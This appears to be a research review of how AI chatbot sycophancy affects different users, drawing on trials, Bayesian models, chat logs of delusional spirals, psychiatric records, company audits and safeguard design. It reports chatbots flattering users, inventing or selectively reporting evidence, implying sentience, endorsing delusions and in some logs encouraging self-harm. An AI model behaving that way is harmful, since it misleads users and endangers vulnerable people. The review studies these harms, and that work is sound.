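The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap significantly more among weekly users (p = 0.02). The researchers report no evidence that frequent users are more susceptible to sycophancy, and say they may be less so. But that test compares an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot, so it measures the benefit of advice and the harm of flattery together. The difference between the two chatbots' effects, shown in the last column, comes closer to isolating sycophancy, and by that measure frequent users seem to be affected more.

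The two groups in that column differ by 0.17, and the published standard errors imply a margin of error of roughly ±0.15. This is weak evidence, especially for a comparison chosen after seeing the results. Participants also reported their AI use after finishing the tasks, although a few short chats probably didn't change how often they remembered using AI. Even so, the same data can make frequent users look less or more vulnerable, depending on the comparison.

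The researchers offer a theory that could explain both results. In this theory, experienced users know roughly how much chatbots flatter and discount the advice accordingly, so they get useful information from an ordinary chatbot. Novices benefit less because they take the flattery at face value. A chatbot that flatters more than people expect would mislead experienced users too, because they wouldn't discount its advice enough.

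Sycophancy may affect political attitudes differently from the decisions in this trial. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) examined conversations about four polarising political issues. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), brief conversations with a sycophantic model in Rathje's study made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports that standard models had no effect on attitudes in Rathje's study, while models made explicitly sycophantic or disagreeable sometimes did. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for a similar rise in self-regard after three weeks and found no significant difference from the neutral chatbot (0.06 standard deviations). These average effects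 don't show whether sycophancy radicalises some people more than others.

### How careful reasoners can be misled

Batista and Griffiths argue that sycophancy can mislead even people who reason correctly. Their example is a classic puzzle in which a person sees the numbers 2-4-6 and tries to work out the rule behind them. If the person guesses "numbers that go up by two", a sycophantic chatbot offers 8-10-12 as a further example. The person counts this as new evidence about the real rule, but it isn't, because the chatbot chose the example to fit the guess.

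Let h be a possible rule, d₀ the numbers the person has already seen and d₁ the chatbot's example. If people state each guess as often as the evidence so far makes it probable, and the chatbot draws its example from whatever they guessed, then

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

The average belief in each rule stays exactly the same, but individual beliefs change. Suppose the evidence makes "up by two" 60% likely and "all even", the true rule, 40% likely. Then 60% of people guess "up by two", see repeated examples that fit, and end up nearly certain of a false rule. The other 40% guess "all even" and end up nearly certain of the truth. The average belief in the true rule is still 40%, so a researcher who measured only that average would see no effect, even though almost everyone had become far more certain and most of them were wrong.

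In this model, the effect on a person depends on whether their first guess is right and whether they realise that the chatbot is tailoring its examples. Careful reasoning offers no protection. The role of awareness resembles the theory in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, where users who expect flattery can correct for it.

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction by having 557 people try to find the rule "all even" over three rounds with one of five chatbots.

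| How the chatbot chose its examples | People who found the rule |
| --- | --- |
| Random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% |
| No instructions, but told to be enthusiastic and validating | 11.8% |
| To confirm the user's guess | 8.4% |
| No instructions (ordinary chatbot) | 5.9% |

People were five times as likely to find the rule when they saw random examples as when they used the ordinary chatbot. It is less clear that confirmation was to blame, because people whose chatbot confirmed their guesses did only 5.7 points worse than people whose chatbot contradicted them, and the difference was not statistically significant. The ordinary chatbot and the one that confirmed guesses also raised people's confidence, but these results may be less reliable because people dropped out unevenly. Final confidence ratings were missing for 16.1% of people who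 saw random examples and 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

The experiment is too small to show who was most easily misled. The analysis included about 100 people per chatbot, and only around six users of the ordinary chatbot found the rule, so dividing those six by age or education would reveal almost nothing.

Inexperience could matter more when people solve technical problems. *Invisible saboteurs* (Bo et al., 2026) found that sycophantic models misled novices in problem-solving tasks. But the experiment had only 24 participants, and because it studied novices, it can't show whether the models would have misled experts less.

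### Traits that only predict the outcome

Some of the evidence on traits that people most often associate with vulnerability comes from studies that did not randomise sycophancy. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports a four-week trial, run by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, that randomised whether participants used text or voice and what kinds of conversation they had. Participants more prone to emotional attachment were lonelier at the end, and those who trusted the chatbot more were more emotionally dependent on it.

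These are correlations between a trait and an outcome, like the earlier link between stubbornness and high ratings. People who attach easily may be lonelier whichever chatbot they use, and people may come to trust a chatbot because they depend on it. Neither result shows that a less sycophantic model would help these people more than others. But attachment is worth measuring at the start of a trial that does randomise sycophancy.

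In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, all 2,610 participants talked with the same sycophantic model, and the researchers randomised only the label above the chat. This design could show which users a label helps, but not which users sycophancy affects most.

The MIT project that LaMontagne describes addresses a more direct question. If sycophancy helps people who lack confidence and harms those who rely on AI too much, the difference between the two groups should be easier to detect than a difference between a moderate harm and a slightly larger one.

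### The modifiers tested so far

The table lists the main tests that used random assignment. A plus or minus sign before a number shows how the effect changes with the trait, and ranges and margins are at 95% confidence. Where the researchers reported only that a result was not significant, the last column shows how large a difference between two halves of the sample the study had an 80% chance of detecting.

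| Possible modifier | Trial and comparison | Result | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warm tone, randomised | Cheng and colleagues, imagined dispute, critical reply | −0.07 points for being in the right | −0.51 to 0.38 |
| Attitude to AI, asked afterwards | Cheng and colleagues, imagined dispute, critical reply | +0.30 points per unit for being in the right | ±0.15 |
| Attitude to AI, asked afterwards | Cheng and colleagues, live chat, critical model | −0.20 points per unit for making amends | ±0.16 |
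| Perceived objectivity, rated afterwards | Cheng and colleagues, imagined dispute, critical reply | +0.72 points for being in the right | Significant, but open to distortion |
| Social ties, agreeableness, prior trust in AI advice | Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks, neutral model | Not significant | 0.43 SDs |
| Closeness to the person they would normally ask | Ibrahim and colleagues, one conversation, neutral model | Not significant | 0.46 SDs |
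| Frequency of AI use | Ibrahim and colleagues, one conversation, neutral model | Not significant | 0.57 SDs |
| Weekly AI use, asked afterwards | *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ordinary chatbot against none | Gap narrowed by 0.16 SDs more | ±0.14 |
| Weekly AI use, asked afterwards | *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, more sycophantic against ordinary chatbot | Gap widened by 0.17 SDs more | Roughly ±0.15 |
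| Direction of leaning, asked beforehand | *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, more sycophantic against ordinary chatbot | Opposite shifts, 0.17 SDs apart | Roughly ±0.07 |

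## Evidence on people the experiments leave out

Sycophancy trials recruited adults who were well enough to sign up for a study and finish it. People in a psychotic or manic episode, people in a suicidal crisis, and children were mostly absent, although clinicians and developers worry about them most. Evidence about these groups comes from chat logs, hospital records, company data and simulations, and none of it from randomly assigning people to different models.

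### Why the trials miss them

Online panels pay adults to complete surveys, so their members tend to be organised and reasonably well. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants to return every other day, which someone in a manic episode is unlikely to manage. Its sample was representative of the US census but could still have included few people with severe mental illness. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07% for signs of psychosis or mania, about one of the trial's 1,364 participants would show them.

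The topics were also mild. Participants chose from a list of 16, including relationships, career decisions and personal habits. Mild topics protect participants, but they make a delusion or a suicidal plan unlikely to come up.

Ethics rules exclude most of the other people missing from the experiments. Mehta, Moore and colleagues write in *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) that the best test of whether chatbots feed delusions would be an experiment that controls the chatbot's behaviour, but that running it would be unethical. Children can't give consent on their own, so most researchers recruit only adults. Yet Moore, Anthis and colleagues report in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) that 13% of American teenagers in one survey said they used generative AI for emotional support.

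### When an effect carries over

Researchers can sometimes predict the effect on people who were not in a trial. In the earlier example, the sycophantic model raised lonely people's ratings by 1.5 points and other people's by 0.5. If 80% of the patients at a clinic are lonely, the predicted average effect there is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.3 points. In general:

average effect in the clinic = Σ τ(x) × (share of the clinic's patients with traits x)

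The prediction is right only if the researchers measured every trait that changes the effect and is more common in one population than in the other. The trial must also have included people with each combination of these traits found in the clinic, a condition called overlap.

Psychosis fails the second condition. If the illness itself makes flattery more persuasive, lonely patients will shift by more than 1.5 points, and reweighting data from healthy lonely people cannot reveal the difference. The effect would also be too small to notice in the trial's average. Even if the 0.07% of users with signs of psychosis or mania all shifted by 6 points, the most that a scale from 1 to 7 allows, they would add only 0.004 points to the average.

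The people in experiments may partly overlap with those left out, because delusional thinking is a matter of degree. Mehta and colleagues note that delusional beliefs are fairly common in the general population, and that clinical delusions differ mainly in how much they preoccupy, convince and distress people. A trial of ordinary adults could therefore measure how prone each person is to such beliefs and test whether sycophancy has a larger effect on those who are more prone. But applying the result to severely ill people would mean extending a trend beyond the data. The effect might grow faster among them, or it might shrink because people who are already certain of a belief can't become more certain.

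### Chat logs of delusional spirals

Moore and colleagues studied 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, and some had told their stories to journalists. The participants' chat logs contain 391,562 messages, so the researchers had a language model label each message for features such as suicidal thoughts or a chatbot's claim to be conscious. The model's labels matched the majority view of three human raters 78% of the time on a sample of 560 items.

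Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of theirs, attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5%, and implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested sources of help in 56.4% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. One of the 19 people died by suicide.

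These figures have no comparison group. In Klem and Peters's test with everyday conflicts, responses from ChatGPT's public website were sycophantic 81.6% of the time. Although the two studies define sycophancy differently, the people who became deluded may have encountered no more of it than other users. Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusion, so their data can't be used to determine what distinguishes users who become deluded from those who don't.

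The direction of causation is also uncertain. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are going to talk for hours may be more likely to become attached.

Mehta and colleagues used the same 19 people's logs to ask whether the chatbot influences the user or only echoes them. They labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. In their statistical model, every endorsement adds to a store of influence that fades with each turn:

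log-odds that the user's next message endorses a delusion = a + b₁ × (faded sum of the chatbot's endorsements) + b₂ × (faded sum of the user's own endorsements)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages. Fitting both gives four kinds of influence:

| Influence | Initial strength (log-odds) | Turns until half has faded | Average accumulated influence (log-odds) |
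| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message strongly but briefly influenced the chatbot, which then tended to continue in the same way on its own. The equations fitted the logs much worse when they left out the chatbot's influence on the user (p < 0.001).

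The results also hint that some users are more susceptible than others. The chatbot's influence on users averaged 1.25, with a standard deviation of 0.62 between users. If it follows a bell curve, 95% of people in delusional spirals would fall between roughly 0 and 2.5, so some would follow the chatbot closely and others hardly at all. Mehta and colleagues describe this as much less variation than in users' influence on the chatbot, which had a standard deviation of 2.39. Relative to their means, though, the two vary about equally (50% and 42%). With only 19 people, either figure could be far off.

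The order of messages also doesn't prove cause. A chatbot's message about a cosmic mission may predict the user's next message only because both belong to a long stretch on that subject. Labelling errors could also create a false impression of influence. The automated labels missed about a fifth of the users' delusional messages. If they miss a delusion in a user's message but detect it in the chatbot's reply, the reply will seem to influence what the user writes next, even if it only reflects what the user already believed.

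Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who had been through such episodes for *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*. These interviews add detail but probably little independent evidence, because Moore and colleagues say that many of their 19 participants also gave interviews for a related study.

### Psychiatric records

Danish researchers searched patients' notes for signs of harm from chatbots instead of waiting for people to come forward. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* covers 53,974 patients seen by the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched more than 10 million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, and found a mention for 126 patients. They judged the notes on 38 of these patients compatible with harm from chatbot use. Delusions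 were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidality or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). The notes on 32 patients described uses that seemed constructive, such as talking through problems or easing loneliness.

The 38 patients are 0.07% of everyone treated and 30% of those whose notes mention a chatbot. As estimates of the risk of harm, the first figure is probably too low, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, and the second is probably too high, because staff had more reason to write about a chatbot if it had caused trouble. Calculating the risk would require the number of patients who used chatbots, which nobody recorded. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German outpatient clinic, notes that estimates of chatbot use are largely missing for clinical populations.

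The notes can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, either. One of the Danish researchers, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, argues in Aarhus University's *New research* that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That may be a sensible precaution, but *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of the literature, concludes that existing reports can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Individual cases often have several possible causes. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the patient's doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors, and not the main one.

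Even a complete register of cases would not identify the group with the largest effect. Suppose 101,000 people use a sycophantic chatbot, and 1,000 of them are prone to psychosis.

| Group | Users | Crises with the sycophantic model | Crises with the comparison model | Extra crises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prone to psychosis | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 100,000 | 50 | 20 | 30 |

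In this example, two-thirds of the 150 people in crisis are prone to psychosis, but sycophancy harms only people who are not prone to it. A list of cases could look the same if sycophancy harmed only those who are prone.

### What companies see in their own data

Companies can observe far more conversations than any hospital, including those that go well. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In some of these, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution or told users that they had a grand spiritual identity.

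The tool also rated "amplifying factors", conditions that might make such distortion more likely. The most common was vulnerability, which was severe in about one in 300 conversations. In general, conversations with stronger amplifying factors more often had the potential for distortion and more often showed signs that it had occurred.

This is the largest body of evidence linking vulnerability to risk in real use, but it doesn't show that vulnerable people are more susceptible. They may bring up different subjects or get more sycophantic replies. The ratings of vulnerability and risk also come from the same transcript, so a user who describes a frightening conspiracy could score high on both. The unit of analysis is the conversation, so someone who writes every night can be counted many times.

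Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) comes closer to counting people, because it kept one conversation per user before selecting about 38,000 in which someone wanted personal advice. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't.

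The figure for spirituality matters because all 19 users in the chat-log study discussed awakening, consciousness or similar themes with their chatbots. Exposure to sycophancy may be highest on a subject that appears in many delusions. But most people who ask about spirituality are presumably not deluded, and Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

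OpenAI's estimates concern users in crisis more directly. *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT's responses to mental health concerns* estimates that in a single week in 2025, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed signs of planning or intending suicide, and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, each 0.15% is 1.2 million people, though the two groups may overlap.

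These figures are shares of a known total, but they have no comparison group. Some people may have turned to ChatGPT because they were already suicidal. Emotional attachment could result from sycophancy or lead people to seek it out. OpenAI also says an update reduced replies that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. That measures the model's behavior, and users' health may have improved much less or not at all.

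### Simulated users and user profiles

Researchers can't expose ill people to a harmful chatbot, so some have a language model play the patient. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*. They combined five vulnerabilities with six aims, such as seeking validation or help with a risky plan, to make 30 user profiles. For each profile, the simulated patient had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total, and another model scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

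Scores were highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania, and rose fastest over the course of those conversations. They also varied greatly between chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 1, GPT-5 scored about 3, and the other seven scored higher. Newer versions generally did better than older ones, except for xAI's Grok. The automated scores correlated only moderately with clinicians' ratings (r = 0.49), but two clinicians rating the same exchange agreed even less (r = 0.41).

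The audit suggests that people with psychosis or mania can get worse replies. It can't show that these replies affect them more than other people, because it used simulated users, who have no beliefs to change. These users also had instructions to provoke unsafe replies, so the scores measure what a chatbot can be led to say rather than what a typical patient would see.

Simulation may also hide differences between patients. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played nearly all the simulated patients, using one description per profile. When Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated a conversation with the same profile and chatbot, the scores were similar, with a reliability of 0.75 (1 means perfect consistency). Real people who share a diagnosis probably differ more, since some doubt their delusions, some conceal them and some have a relative who reads the chat.

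*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) addresses the need for tests grounded in real cases. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares conversations held through developer interfaces with conversations in the apps people use. Both can help measure exposure more realistically, but neither measures susceptibility.

Another approach keeps the reply fixed and changes the person it is for. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, collected three models' answers to questions about health and money, such as how to manage debt. Professionals wrote profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. A language model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without a profile of the user and once with one.

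When rated without a user profile, answers scored about 5, which the scale defines as safe. The same answers scored about 3, or somewhat unsafe, when rated for highly vulnerable people. Exposure can't explain the gap, because the answers were identical. Susceptibility doesn't explain it either, because the researchers define safety by what happens if the user acts on the advice. The ratings mainly measure the stakes for the user. For example, losing money on a risky investment does more harm to someone with no savings.

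Kempermann and colleagues then tested whether users could protect themselves by saying more about themselves. They added up to five facts about the person to the question, choosing facts that users were likely to mention or that professionals thought mattered for safety. Neither kind of disclosure closed the gap completely. However, the researchers did not formally check the ratings against human judgement, and a model may rate any answer lower after reading a list of someone's troubles.

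### How an ideal reasoner can become deluded

All these studies start from people who seem vulnerable. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) argues, as Batista and Griffiths do, that sycophancy can mislead even a careful reasoner, but it applies the argument to long conversations. It mentions Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who came to believe after weeks of talking with a chatbot that he was trapped in a false universe.

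In their mathematical model, a user wants to know whether vaccines are safe. They are, but she starts out undecided, at 50%. She and the chatbot then go through 100 rounds of conversation:

1. The user says either that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous, choosing each answer with the probability she gives it.
2. The chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
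3. With probability π, the chatbot is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports what she has just said, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report multiplies the odds of one answer by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. To become 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she needs odds of 99 to 1, so misleading reports must outnumber accurate ones by 12 (1.5¹² ≈ 130). This almost never happens with an impartial chatbot, because most reports point towards the truth.

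Now suppose chance has already led her to believe, and say, that vaccines are dangerous. The probability that the next report misleads her is

π + 0.4 × (1 − π) = 0.4 + 0.6π

When π, the probability that the chatbot replies sycophantically, is above 1/6, the chatbot responds to a user's false belief with reports that strengthen it more than half the time. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of several values of π. The share of users who reached 99% confidence in the false belief rose with π, reaching half when the chatbot was always sycophantic.

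Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. The chance that at least one of the two real pieces of evidence points the wrong way is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, so a chatbot that selects flattering truths misleads the convinced user with probability 0.4 + 0.24π. This probability exceeds one half when π is above about 0.42. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that π was 50% to 70% for leading models in 2025.

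Warning users also helps only partly. In another version, the user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how often from its replies. Fewer users become deluded than without the warning, but when π is between 0.1 and 0.5, more do than with an impartial chatbot. Above 0.5, flattery becomes easier to spot. If the chatbot reports only true evidence, its selective reporting is harder to detect, and informed users do worse than with a chatbot that invents evidence.

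Every user in a given simulation starts with the same belief and reasons in the same way, yet some learn the truth and others end up certain of a falsehood. Luck in the first few rounds explains much of the difference. If real conversations work like this, sycophancy could severely harm a minority of users, and no trait measured beforehand would predict who they are. But traits could still matter, because users in the model who start out more confident of the truth are less likely to become deluded.

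Chandra and colleagues model the user of a sycophantic chatbot as an ideal reasoner, and they regard her as the upper limit of how well people could resist it. That is doubtful, because a stubborn person who ignored the chatbot would be safer. The modelled user also learns only from the chatbot, so the model fits isolated people better than those with friends who might disagree. It explains how a false belief can take hold more convincingly than it explains psychosis, because the user would change her mind if the evidence changed, whereas psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that contrary evidence does not change.

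### Ethical trials with people at high risk

Researchers can't justify making a chatbot more sycophantic towards someone with psychosis, but they may be able to justify randomly assigning consenting users either to the product they already use or to a franker version. Nobody would get more flattery than before, and the difference between the groups would show how much harm the existing level of sycophancy does. However, Mehta and colleagues point out that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work, so a blunt chatbot might drive a patient away or make them more insistent. Clinicians would need to follow participants closely and be able to stop the trial.

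A company that already plans to release a less sycophantic model could randomise the order in which users get it. In such a stepped roll-out, a quarter of users might switch each week for four weeks. During the second week, researchers would compare the half who had switched with the half who hadn't, so that news or holidays that week would affect both groups equally. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice, but comparing the models doesn't show how the change affected users. A stepped roll-out could measure that, although the result would include the effect of everything new in the release, not just the reduction in sycophancy.

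A trial would need about a million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in weekly signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.06% of users, so only a large company could run it. It would also need to measure outcomes outside the chat, for example with a follow-up survey or, with consent, medical records. Otherwise, deluded users who moved to a competitor because they found the new model unsympathetic would look as if they had recovered.

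Trials run with clinics could use far fewer people, because bad outcomes are more common among patients. If 20% of a clinic's patients normally relapsed within six months, a trial could detect a reduction to 15% with about 900 people in each group. Patients could join while they were stable and able to consent, and their own doctors could watch for signs of relapse. The clinicians who reported the case of manic psychosis suggest exploring a care plan that restricts chatbot use during acute illness. Patients could agree to such a plan in advance, and researchers could randomly assign some of them to it and others to usual care. That trial would test the effect of chatbot use in general, so researchers would need to add a group that uses a less sycophantic chatbot to isolate the effect of sycophancy.

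Clinics can start more simply, by asking every patient which chatbots they use, how often and what for. The answers would supply the denominator that the Danish study lacked. In studies of children, researchers could ask both parent and child to agree, and compare only versions they had good reason to think safe. Patients, teenagers and ordinary adults could all answer the same questions about loneliness and delusional thinking before their trials began. Researchers could then compare people with similar scores across the groups and see where predictions based on ordinary adults fail for the others.

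## Choosing whom a safeguard should protect

Developers and lawmakers are already protecting some users without waiting for such trials. They can protect the people most likely to come to harm, the people a safeguard would help most, or everyone. The first two options require a targeted safeguard, which applies only to users or conversations identified as vulnerable. Training a model to be less sycophantic is a universal safeguard, because it changes the replies every user gets.

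### Highest risk or largest effect

A person at high risk may gain nothing from a safeguard. In the earlier example of ruinous purchases, a developer who ranked users by risk would put those in a manic episode first, but giving them a franker model would prevent none of the purchases.

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) measured the effect of this mistake at community colleges in New York. In 2017, a randomly chosen half of 25,167 students received texts and emails reminding them to renew their applications for financial aid. The reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%. The paper then estimated how much of this gain would have remained if only half of the students could get reminders.

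| Students who get reminders | Share of the full gain |
| --- | --- |
| The half least likely to apply without one | Less than a third |
| A random half | Half |
| The half with the largest effects predicted by a causal forest | 68% |
| The half with the largest effects predicted by a simpler model | 75% |

Choosing the students who seemed to need help most was worse than choosing at random. A text message probably could not help many of them. Students who had dropped out, for instance, responded less.

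The simpler model assumes that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same number:

log-odds of applying = α(x) + βT

Here α(x) depends on the student's traits, T is 1 for students who get reminders and 0 for the rest, and β is the effect of the reminders. If the reminders multiply the odds by 1.4, a student's chance of applying rises from 5% to 7%, from 50% to 58%, or from 90% to 93%. The gain is largest for students whose chance was near 50%. A franker chatbot might likewise help people who are wavering the most and do little for someone already certain of a delusion, though nobody has tested this.

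*Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach versus conventional high-risk approach* (Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa, 2023) compared the two rules using 10,672 patients from two trials of intensive blood pressure treatment. The conventional rule is to treat people whose systolic blood pressure is 130 or more. A causal forest predicted a benefit for 79% of patients who met this threshold, but also for 84% of patients with lower blood pressure. The conventional rule would treat 1,673 people with no predicted benefit and leave out 2,293 who were predicted to benefit.

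The researchers report that intensive treatment cut the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events by 9.36 percentage points among patients predicted to benefit, compared with 1.65 points among those with high blood pressure. The 9.36 figure is hard to believe, because the reduction across all patients was only 1.6 points, from 9.3% to 7.7%, and the forest had predicted a benefit for 80% of them. For both figures to be right, intensive treatment would have had to raise the risk for the remaining 20% by about 30 points. The study is better evidence that the two rules choose different people than it is of how much harm the choice prevents.

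Inoue adds in *The High-benefit Approach* (2025) that people at high risk who gain little from one treatment may need a different one. For example, a manic user may still need a doctor if a franker chatbot doesn't help. Some people would also give priority to the worst off, even if this prevented less harm overall. Athey and colleagues cite research in development economics that compares targeting by "impact" with targeting by "deprivation".

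Ranking people by their risk of harm is easier than ranking them by how much a safeguard would help them. Developers can estimate risk using only records of what happened to earlier users, but estimating benefit requires a randomised trial of the safeguard, large enough to show who gains most. No sycophancy trial has yet identified those users reliably, so developers who target a safeguard now have to rely on risk or a rough proxy such as age.

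### Rose's argument for protecting everyone

A developer who could perfectly identify the most affected users might still prevent more harm by protecting everyone. Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist, made this argument about disease in the 1980s. If a chatbot has one million users and sycophancy is far more dangerous for 1% of them, the other 990,000 could still suffer more harm in total because there are so many of them.

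| Group | Users | Chance that sycophancy seriously harms them | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerable | 10,000 | 5% | 500 |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 0.2% | 1,980 |

A vulnerable user is 25 times as likely to be harmed as anyone else, but 80% of the cases occur outside the vulnerable group. Halving the risk in that group would prevent 250 cases, while a universal safeguard that cut everyone's risk by a tenth would prevent 248.

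Rose gave a real example of this pattern. Mothers aged 40 or over had by far the highest risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, but had only 13% of the affected babies. Mothers under 30 had half of the affected babies, because they had most of the babies overall.

He also warned that a cause is hard to see when everyone is exposed to it. If everybody smoked 20 cigarettes a day, comparing people with and without lung cancer would reveal only differences in susceptibility, and the disease would look genetic. Similarly, if nearly every chatbot flatters its users, psychiatrists who compare users who became deluded with those who didn't will find predispositions and may overlook the flattery.

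The main weakness of a universal safeguard is that it does very little for each person. In the example, it lowers an ordinary user's risk from 0.2% to 0.18%, preventing one case for every 5,000 people. John notes in *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* that people have used Rose's reasoning to justify controversial policies, such as minimum alcohol prices and routine statin prescriptions.

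Because the benefit per person is so small, the change would do more harm than good if it deprived each of the million users of warmth worth more than about 1/4,000 of a case of harm. The MIT researchers whom LaMontagne describes point out that people sometimes respond better to advice from someone kind and supportive. They distinguish numerical sycophancy, in which a model moves its answer towards the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, in which it delivers the answer with flattery and reassurance.

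A safeguard for all users might make a chatbot's answers less sycophantic while keeping its tone warm. Making chatbots colder may not help, since a machine-like tone gave users no detectable protection in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm can make them more sycophantic, which suggests that developers may find it hard to keep the warmth without the sycophancy.

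Rose's comparison also counts every case as equally bad. If cases in the vulnerable group are psychotic episodes and cases elsewhere are lost friendships, the vulnerable group could suffer more harm in total. In this example, that happens when its cases are at least four times as bad as the others.

Rose thought it reasonable to presume that removing an unnatural exposure is safe, but he wanted evidence before giving a new protective measure to a whole population. In one trial, the cholesterol drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 a year. Making a model flatter less often is closer to removing an exposure, at least if the standard is the advice people give each other, while warnings and session limits are new protective measures.

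Developers can use both kinds of safeguard. Cutting everyone's risk by a tenth and then halving the remaining risk in the vulnerable group would prevent 473 cases.

### How many flagged users are vulnerable

The targeted safeguard in this example reaches exactly the right people. In practice, a developer needs a tool to find them. Its sensitivity is the share of vulnerable users whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of other users whom it leaves alone. How often a flag is correct also depends on the prevalence, which is the share of all users who are vulnerable:

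share of flagged users who are vulnerable = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The table shows the results for one million users if sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 99%.

| Prevalence | Vulnerable users flagged | Vulnerable users missed | Other users flagged | Flagged users who are vulnerable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.07% | 630 | 70 | 9,993 | 6% |
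| 1% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9,900 | 48% |

The upper row uses OpenAI's weekly estimate for psychosis and mania. With 800 million weekly users, the tool would wrongly flag about 8 million people. Its specificity would have to be about 99.94% for half of its flags to be correct.

OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, saying that it must tolerate some false alarms to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. False alarms also make the 0.07% figure uncertain. If nobody were ill, a tool that wrongly flagged 0.07% of users would still produce this figure, unless the company corrected for such errors. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates significantly.

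False alarms also accumulate. If the tool checked every user weekly and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag 41% of healthy users at least once in a year. The true share would be lower, because a tool tends to make the same mistake about the same people.

Whether 6% is good enough depends on what happens to the people flagged. At that rate, the tool flags about 16 other people for every vulnerable user, so the safeguard is worthwhile only if it helps a vulnerable user more than 16 times as much as it burdens someone flagged by mistake. Showing a helpline number probably meets that condition, but suspending an account or alerting relatives may not.

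### Objections to profiling users

To identify vulnerable users, a company may have to use their private conversations to infer something they have never told anyone. A suspected diagnosis is sensitive even if it is wrong, and it could leak or reach advertisers. People who learn that the company makes such inferences may stop confiding in the chatbot, or hide the signs that would have gotten them help.

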